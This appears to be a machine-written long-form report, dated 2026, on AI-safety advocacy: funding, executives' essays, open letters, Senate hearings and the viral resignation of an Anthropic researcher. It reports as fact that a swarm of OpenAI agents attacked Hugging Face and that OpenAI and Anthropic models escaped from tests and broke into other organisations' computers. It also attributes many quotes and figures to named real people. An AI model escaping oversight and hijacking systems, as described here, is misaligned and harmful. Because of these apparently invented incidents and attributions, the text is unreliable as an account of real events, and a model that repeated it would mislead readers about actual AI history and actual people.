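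The evidence that the creators of Humans First controlled its message is much weaker. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's programme who helped to found the group, doesn't believe that AI will bring collective ruin. He left in April, when the group split along party lines and became a conservative organisation under Kremer. It then turned to opposing data centres, a cause with far more popular support than preventing extinction. At a protest in New Jersey, people already objected to a data centre near their homes, and none of those Transformer's reporter spoke to seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. A local organiser had discovered Kremer's cause through a Facebook advertisement, but there was no record that Humans First had paid for it.

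Some safety advocates prefer to reach the public through online creators who already have an audience. In the spring of 2026, the Frame Fellowship held an event in Berkeley for creators whose usual subjects included romance novels, climate change and technology tips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Some of the advice came from Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic. Creators who learned the warning at the same event are not independent sources for it. The Inquirer is one of the newspapers that OpenAI and Microsoft fund through Lenfest. Its readers would have reason to want both the creators' shared source and the newspaper's funding disclosed.

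### The coming donations

Much more money may be coming. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Anton Leicht argued that employees of the frontier labs would soon become very rich as their companies went public, and that many would want to spend the money on making AI safe. He thought only a handful of organisations in Washington were ready to receive it. A group needs a reputation, experienced political staff and tested messages before it can spend large sums well, and the groups that already have these attract the next donation.

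Leicht complains that these groups all reject compromises now because they expect public concern to keep rising and hope for a stricter law later. They have also built an alliance with trade unions, child-safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never accept a deal that gives up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI.

Leicht's example is a draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, they left out the bill's safety provisions, linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, and showed a candlelight vigil for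 dead children. If his description is fair, donors worried about catastrophe were paying for advertisements that didn't explain why they fear AI.

The donors disagree widely. Leicht says some want labs to keep their best models internal, others want gradual public release, and some want the government to nationalise the labs. When all of them have to give through the same few groups, the public hears one position. He also expects a single visible cluster of groups to be easy to attack, since an opponent can discredit it for a fraction of what the cluster spends. He wants many separate organisations, including ones that campaign for a pause and ones that combine strict security at the frontier with free markets elsewhere.

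Leicht takes seriously one counterargument, that it may be better to put everything behind the coalition that can win. On this view, Democrats will probably lead on regulating technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. Leicht replies that money has diminishing returns. It can persuade some politicians to take up the issue, but after that it mostly pays for expensive contests like the one Bores lost.

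Leicht admits that he liked the Trahan–Obernolte draft and wanted it to get a better hearing, and he gives no count of organisations or grants to show how concentrated the field is. The elections gave him some support, since Public First's Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, as one might expect if a coalition can speak to only one party. But a bad year for Republicans in general would have produced the same result.

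Other developments suggest the field is already becoming more varied. Gage lists Dream NYC, a committee funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, as an ally of Public First. Teachers' unions and AI company employees have given to Guardrails Alliance, whose supporters see the main problem as who controls AI. Its stated aim is to make the industry's money "politically toxic". It spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, one from each party, and both lost.

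## What founders say: essays, open letters and hearings

Founders of AI companies can reach the public without paying for advertisements or fellowships. In January 2026 Dario Amodei gave Axios a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI before he published it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as "Anthropic's warning to the world". Few academics or campaigners could place a text of that length so easily. Founders also sign open letters and testify before legislatures. They choose their own words in all of these settings, so the texts are better evidence of what they want the public to hear than news quotes are.

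### What executives write about AI

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied essays, opinion articles and book chapters by the people who run or finance the largest AI companies. He defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, the managing partners of four big venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, the two top executives of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He searched for texts of at least 750 words published since 2017 and found 32. He kept two by each of the seven people who had written the most: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Demis Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, so the study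 omits two of the best-known voices in the field.

The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled each sentence that expressed or contradicted this trust, and each one in which the writer dealt with a worry about AI. He gave central ideas a weight of 2 and lesser ones a weight of 1, and adjusted for length. If *P* is a text's total for the doctrine and *A* its total against, then

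adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*)

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the range was wide. Andreessen's two essays and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* were strongly and one-sidedly in favour. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the furthest in the other direction. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, and all 13 dealt with it in a way that favoured technology, for example by proposing a technical fix. The fourteenth, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no risks.

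Pérez-Urbina calls the move from a risk to a technical fix "insidious", but his weights partly build in that judgement. Admitting a risk adds 1 to *A*, and proposing a technical remedy adds 2 to *P*. If a founder warns that models may deceive users and proposes a tool for detecting deception, the text moves one point towards the doctrine, however good the tool is, whereas proposing a law instead moves it three points away. Pérez-Urbina also coded the texts alone and gives no measure of how well a second reader would agree with him.

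He reports as well that executives became more enthusiastic after the launch of ChatGPT, since the scores of five of the seven authors rose from their first text to their second. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 23 percent of the time:

(21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 29/128 ≈ 0.23

Two texts per person can't establish a trend, particularly when, as with Amodei, one is a speech to a safety summit and the other is an essay on AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that the differences between texts may reflect their audiences.

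Pérez-Urbina's method, critical discourse analysis, treats language as a way of exercising power and examines what a text makes seem natural. It can show that Altman wrote about AI as the culmination of human history, but not whether he or any reader believed it. Pérez-Urbina leaves the effect on readers to future surveys and experiments. Still, he found that technology executives' longer writing was mostly hopeful up to March 2025, when he collected the texts. This is evidence against the idea that they mostly spread fear.

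### Four statements and their wording

Executives also sign statements that other people have drafted. Four collective statements since 2023 have done much to shape the public argument about dangerous AI. Readers who see only the number of signatures can easily misjudge what the signatories agreed on.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The first 1,100 signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023).

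The letter's reasons included propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Its first footnote cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models. Someone worried about any one of these could sign. The institute acknowledged this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which included a disclaimer that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. But the broad list of worries did not win over the AI ethics community. Gebru and her co-authors published a reply objecting to the focus on imagined future minds and asking regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploited workers.

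Eighteen of the 19 executives Pérez-Urbina studied did not sign the pause letter, which he takes as evidence that they diverged from the safety discourse of the time. That reading is doubtful, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later. The statement was a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, date or remedy, so scientists who wanted all large training runs stopped could sign it, and so could chief executives who were planning the next one. The statement is therefore good evidence that the heads of the leading labs were willing to call extinction a serious risk, but it doesn't show that they wanted to slow down.

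The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 demanded much more: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter described the supporters as a bipartisan coalition and counted more than 50,000 of them soon after the launch; the institute later listed 134,015. They included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People who think superintelligence can never be safe can sign alongside people who expect to solve the problem in ten years, since both accept the conditions and disagree only about when, if ever, they will be met. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how governments would enforce the ban.

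*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from employees of frontier AI companies, with support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Its signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI will kill everyone, admired the drafting. He noted that the drafters avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", separated preparing to act from acting, and left out the full extent of the existential threat. People could therefore sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

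The signatories' own comments support his point. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and of what humanity must do to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google, lead author of a well-known paper on the social harms of language models, began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar comparison to argue against treating AI as a new species. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before any government got involved.

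| Statement | Organiser | Signatures | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at first | Priority for extinction risk, with no specific measure |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 | A ban until scientists and the public are satisfied |
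| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Lab employees and two non-profits | 1,134 on the first day | US support for tools that could slow AI research later |

The people with the most inside knowledge made the smallest demand. That may be because they know a pause is impractical, or because a stronger text would have lost them colleagues' signatures or their employers' goodwill. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report, quotes supportive posts by both OpenAI and Anthropic, so employees there were hardly defying their employers by signing.

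The signatories are also concentrated in a few companies. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a launch-day copy of the list, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These four companies account for 98 percent of the names and Anthropic alone for 47 percent, although it is far smaller than Google or Meta. The phrase "employees of frontier AI companies" is accurate, but a reader might take it to mean that opinion was similar across the industry, which these counts don't show.

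### Amodei's essay and the replies

The idea of slowing AI development had circulated for months before Amodei published his own call for it in September 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported in June that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement. In July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios described the difficulty as being that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

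Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees had and argued that the labs must slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what could happen if a more capable swarm were equally misaligned. His plan has three steps:

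1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

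Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that "pacing" did not mean halting training. He dismissed the 2023 pause proposal because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop the process that worried Amodei most, in which labs use their unreleased models to build better ones. Gibson (2026) wrote in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call for a global slowdown was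 gaining traction. But Altman had matched only one step of Amodei's plan, and Musk had committed to none.

What is known about other leaders' positions mostly predates the essay. In July, Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named Hassabis among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' statement. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly all of the labs, opposed a slowdown. The day before the employees' statement, Nvidia responded to the Hugging Face attack by announcing a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools, a measure that did not require anyone to reduce chip purchases.

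Much of the press learned about the danger from Amodei's own text, and some of it misread him. He used the shorthand "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" for an incident in which Hugging Face was the victim. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described it as "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face" that had gone wrong, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* described it as an experiment by the two. The reporters probably relied on the essay for the facts as well as the argument, which is considerable influence for one executive's website.

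In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with a way of pacing the frontier. He noted that a White House accord with the leading companies had meanwhile recommended steps similar to his first one. He also described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

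If that becomes the common ground, a person who wants a pause will look extreme next to a chief executive who also warns of catastrophe. The choice of evaluators also affects who gets heard. Amodei's example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and works in the same small safety field as many of Anthropic's staff. Embedded evaluators would know things that no outside critic could, so reporters would call them first.

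### Who gets an official invitation

Hearing witnesses are easier to count than newspaper sources because each hearing has only a few. Between May and September 2023, the US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology held three hearings on how to oversee AI.

| Hearing | From companies | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus |
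| July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| September 2023 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog |

Five of the nine witnesses came from companies and four from universities. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all signed the extinction statement that year. Only Hartzog, a privacy lawyer, worked mainly on the kinds of harm that concern AI ethics researchers. No witness represented workers, consumers or a civil rights group. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and at a later hearing, in September 2024, the subcommittee heard four critics with experience inside the industry, including Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team with Gebru.

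Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited a wider range of people to his closed AI forums. At the first, in September 2023, senators heard from Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and Bill Gates, as well as the trade union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, the civil rights leader Maya Wiley, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems for bias. Photographers at the door were mostly interested in the billionaires. An invitation to a private meeting gives someone access to senators, but much less public voice if photographers focus on other guests.

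Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's list of participants included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, as well as AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. More than 100 organisations and individuals still complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most. Both sides could be right, since the hosts had built the programme around the risks of frontier models, and a guest from AI Now who wanted to discuss anything else had to depart from it.

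The next summits show how quickly a change of government can change what officials discuss. At Seoul in May 2024, as Pérez-Urbina recounts, 16 companies made safety commitments, but the agenda expanded to include innovation. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. If one school of thought had controlled official discussion of AI, it would probably not have lost control of the agenda within 15 months. Bennett's indexing hypothesis fits better, because the range of acceptable opinion changed when powerful governments changed their views.

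The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. It heard from the secretary-general, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Private forums can be even narrower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) is part of a series whose speakers are chief executives, a format that excludes union leaders and independent scholars.

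The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, selects people differently. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members to the advisory panel for its first full edition in January 2025, and 96 experts contributed in all. Companies could comment on drafts but did not control the text. This gives scientists from countries without a frontier lab a formal role, which newspapers and Senate committees seldom do. Prominent individuals still have influence, however, because Bengio chairs the report.

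### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics believe founders warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. Quartz commented that Amodei's January essay also read as a "positioning statement". In September, Amodei complained about people who accuse Anthropic of hype or regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it regulates.

There are several reasons to suspect that founders' warnings serve their companies' interests. Founders who warn that their product could overturn civilisation are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful, and Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering when Amodei wrote the September essay. Regulation can protect large companies from small ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion and 20 percent for a start-up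 that takes in $50 million. An agreed limit on the pace of development would also tend to preserve the labs' current ranking. Amodei comes close to presenting this as a benefit when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

His position on rivals fits the same pattern. He wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted in July that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from an open letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Such models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them. Not all the rules it has supported burden small companies, either. California's SB 53, which it endorsed in 2025, puts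 its heaviest requirements on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The behaviour of other executives counts against the marketing theory. If fear sold AI, the people with the most to sell should have been spreading it, but Pérez-Urbina found that they mostly promised prosperity. Huang, who has an enormous interest in demand for AI, tells people to worry less. At most, warnings may be good marketing for a company such as Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its competitors. Even that explanation fits the timing poorly, because Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

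Defenders of the warnings also point out that companies have tried to keep their staff quiet, and argue that a company wanting as much alarm as possible would not silence the people best placed to raise it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its most prominent safety teams.

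But a company might want to control which warnings become public. A founder can warn about humanity's future without mentioning a product or a manager, while an engineer's warning may reveal that a particular test was skipped. The gag agreements therefore refute only the simplest version of the charge, that any fear is good publicity. Employees still seem to think that speaking carries some risk. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 267 withheld their names, even though the two largest groups of signatories worked for companies that welcomed it.

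Costs are a better test of sincerity than words. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a founder is sincere or merely strategic. The observer can update on anything the founder does with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere founder does it ÷ chance that a strategic one does)

If sincere and strategic founders are equally likely to publish an alarming essay, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the essay is no evidence of sincerity. But suppose 60 percent of sincere founders would let in outside evaluators who are free to report embarrassing incidents, and only 20 percent of strategic founders would. Starting from even odds, letting them in raises the odds that a founder is sincere to 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance. These percentages are invented, but they show why Amodei's first step is stronger evidence than the rest of his essay. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun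 working with embedded evaluators. How much Anthropic risks by this commitment will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

By this standard, people who give something up are the most credible. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public about AI, and Jacob Coxon, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he is judging his own company. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest because she finds Amodei intellectually honest and willing to concede points. Her impression is reasonable, but a skilled strategist would also try to appear that way.

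Founders may also be sincere but wrong. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely than others to start a frontier lab, so founders as a group will tend to overestimate the technology. Their work then gives them reasons to keep believing, since an executive who spends billions of dollars on computing needs AI to be as important as he thinks.

Founders could also be too calm about the risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify running a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's optimism is the convenient belief, and his public warnings are too mild.

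A founder's sincerity or self-interest doesn't show whether a warning is true, so it helps when the founder makes a claim that others can check. In September 2026, for example, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. "Could be capable" is a hedge, but independent testers can measure how far such agents get in simulated networks, and the 12 months end in September 2027.

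## One resignation and the reaction to it, September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he thought the AI companies were risking everyone's lives. He was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had trained language models there, and he had almost no public voice before the announcement. His account had almost no earlier posts, but by 25 September the thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026) in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*.

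### What Coxon claimed and what he had not seen

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which developers feed a model huge amounts of text and code, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes at length his central claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

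He also tried to explain why such people carry on. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that those at Anthropic had, but wanted to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

The rest of the thread was more hopeful than the lines newspapers quoted. Yeniçağ's Turkish report, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, translates most of it. Coxon was optimistic about coordination, and thought "warning shots" such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. He was less confident about preventing a global race, which he thought might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

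Coxon did not claim to have seen wrongdoing at Anthropic. In Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. When WIRED asked whether it was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", as amuse reports. In the same interview he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He worried about the future because he expected any company in a race to eventually start skipping steps in overseeing its models. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's first story, quotes him as saying things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

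Some coverage made this sound like testimony. Fortune ran an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, under a headline about "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He had worked at Anthropic for four months. Many supporters and critics called him a whistleblower, but he rejected the word because he had not revealed any company secrets.

Coxon had made two kinds of claim. One was a forecast that AI may kill everyone, and three years of pretraining models don't make anyone a reliable forecaster of that. The other was a claim about the present, that his colleagues believe this forecast. He was well placed to make that claim, and they could confirm or deny it.

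### The first day

The Wall Street Journal had interviewed Coxon beforehand and had a story ready. The clock times below come from amuse, who thinks an organised network promoted the thread.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 pm, 8 September | The Journal publishes its story |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:20 pm | Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project share it with comments |
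| About 8:30 pm | Someone who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving becomes the 14th person to do so |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees with Coxon |
| The next morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois does so 42 minutes later |

The writer is partisan, but most of these details are timestamps on public posts that anyone can check. The order of the first sharers comes from Parker Thayer, whom amuse describes as an investigator.

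Hubinger's post probably mattered more than any of the early shares. He leads alignment science at Anthropic and was among the 17 experts McLean had interviewed about the safety field. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here", and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of his answer, that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were.

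By the next day, two serving team leaders had confirmed Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe, but not the forecast itself. Hubinger's 10 percent is one person's judgement, and amuse reasonably argues that a number from a senior employee starts to look like a company estimate.

Coxon gave interviews to Axios, WIRED and the Fox News anchor Bret Baier. He had also asked to appear on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, but cancelled on the morning of the recording.

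Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In Britain a former Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Sanders used the thread to argue for a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which he and Representative Greg Casar had announced five days before Coxon resigned.

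Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Amuse reports 123 million views after 24 hours. If that figure and Johnston's are both right, about 70 percent of the thread's views by 25 September came on the first day.

### The case for coordination

Sacks argued on *All-In* that somebody had orchestrated the resignation. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) gives his remarks in French translation. He said that the account was nearly blank, that three well-funded "doomer" groups had spread the thread within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn funded all three. Because the Journal's story had appeared minutes before the thread, he concluded that the paper must have had the news under embargo. He did not believe that a junior employee would normally get such treatment.

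He was right about the embargo. A newspaper reported the resignation 18 minutes before the announcement, so somebody must have told it beforehand. But giving a news organisation a story in advance is ordinary publicity, and Dario Amodei had done the same when he gave Axios his January essay. The embargo shows that Coxon wanted attention and planned how to get it.

The funding is also fairly well documented. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to Encode AI and the AI Futures Project. However, the third grant on amuse's list is to the AI Policy Institute, a different organization from the AI Policy Network, where Wildeford works. The record does not link the money to the posts, and amuse says messages showing who introduced Coxon to the Journal's reporter would help settle the matter.

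Sacks also suggested that Coxon had joined Anthropic with this exit already in mind. The evidence is a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics, and a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Even amuse declines to rely on this, noting that both facts fit either story. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and Coxon gave his up by leaving after four. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, which suggests he was not trying to protect that investment.

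The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further than Sacks. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated effort that used the lab employees' letter in July, the Hugging Face attack and then Coxon. Much of its evidence is biographical ties. For instance, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two non-profits behind the letter, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. The article also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, although Max Tegmark heads it. Such ties show who was likely to agree with Coxon, but people tend to share posts they agree with even if no one asks them to.

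### Friends, group chats and an advance story

The Journal published its own account in a profile of Coxon, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon told the paper that he had decided alone to leave the industry and had only afterwards asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They soon helped to spread what he wrote. Some were researchers at non-profits, and some of those non-profits have funders with links to effective altruism. The Journal has a stake in this account, because its own exclusive is one of the events to be explained. Still, the account fits the timings at least as well as Sacks's does. By this account, Coxon's statement to Baier that he had worked with no one is true only in a narrow sense.

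Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar view two days after the thread. He called the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and denied that it was a mass political campaign. He guessed that Coxon had asked safety groups in private chats that morning to spread the word, which he considers normal practice. Lambert supports open models, fears that the episode will hurt them, and thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no reason to protect Coxon. His best argument is that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so widely.

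The timing also involved some luck. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, who has one of the largest podcast audiences in the world, came out the same day, and Kokotajlo used much the same language about AI killing everyone. Sacks thought this looked like part of the plan. Lambert agreed that it made the whole thing look like a well-executed campaign, but didn't think it was one.

Coxon's life also shows how small this community is. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, joined London's rationalists after university and then took a job building language models, much like the imaginary student whom Ahmed and colleagues describe. At Newspeak House he went to parties with Logan Graham, who now tests models for national security threats at Anthropic. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had been on the British International Mathematical Olympiad team with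 him. Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but according to the Journal he had left for METR in late August.

Benton's agreement is therefore weaker independent confirmation than it first appears. On the other hand, Coxon was never an activist. A former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher", and he kept working on pretraining after a friend urged him to stop because it might be dangerous.

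### An audience that was ready

Neither account so far explains why this resignation drew so many more views than earlier ones. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon passed 100 million in less time. The safety groups and their funders already existed in February, so their existence can't explain the hundredfold difference between Sharma and Coxon. Sacks would need to show that they did something new in September, and the best candidate for that is the story in the Journal.

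Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had changed. In several trackers, opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

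The disclosures about the models are a more convincing cause than the data centres. People who oppose a data centre often worry about electricity bills, which have little to do with human extinction. But stories about AI systems attacking real companies made Coxon's warning easier to believe, and Huamani and Nolan used them as background when they reported it.

Lichtenberg adds a less flattering mechanism, the information cascade, in which people copy those before them and stop using their own judgement. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the standard model in 1992. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each reader's private judgement is right 60 percent of the time. Two readers have endorsed the claim, each relying on their own judgement. A third reader who privately doubts it should work out the odds that it is true as

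(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

The first two terms are the earlier endorsements and the last is the reader's own doubt. The odds still favour the claim, so the third reader endorses it too. Every later reader is in the same position, so thousands of endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the claim is false, the first two readers will still both endorse it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and in those cases the crowd will be wrong.

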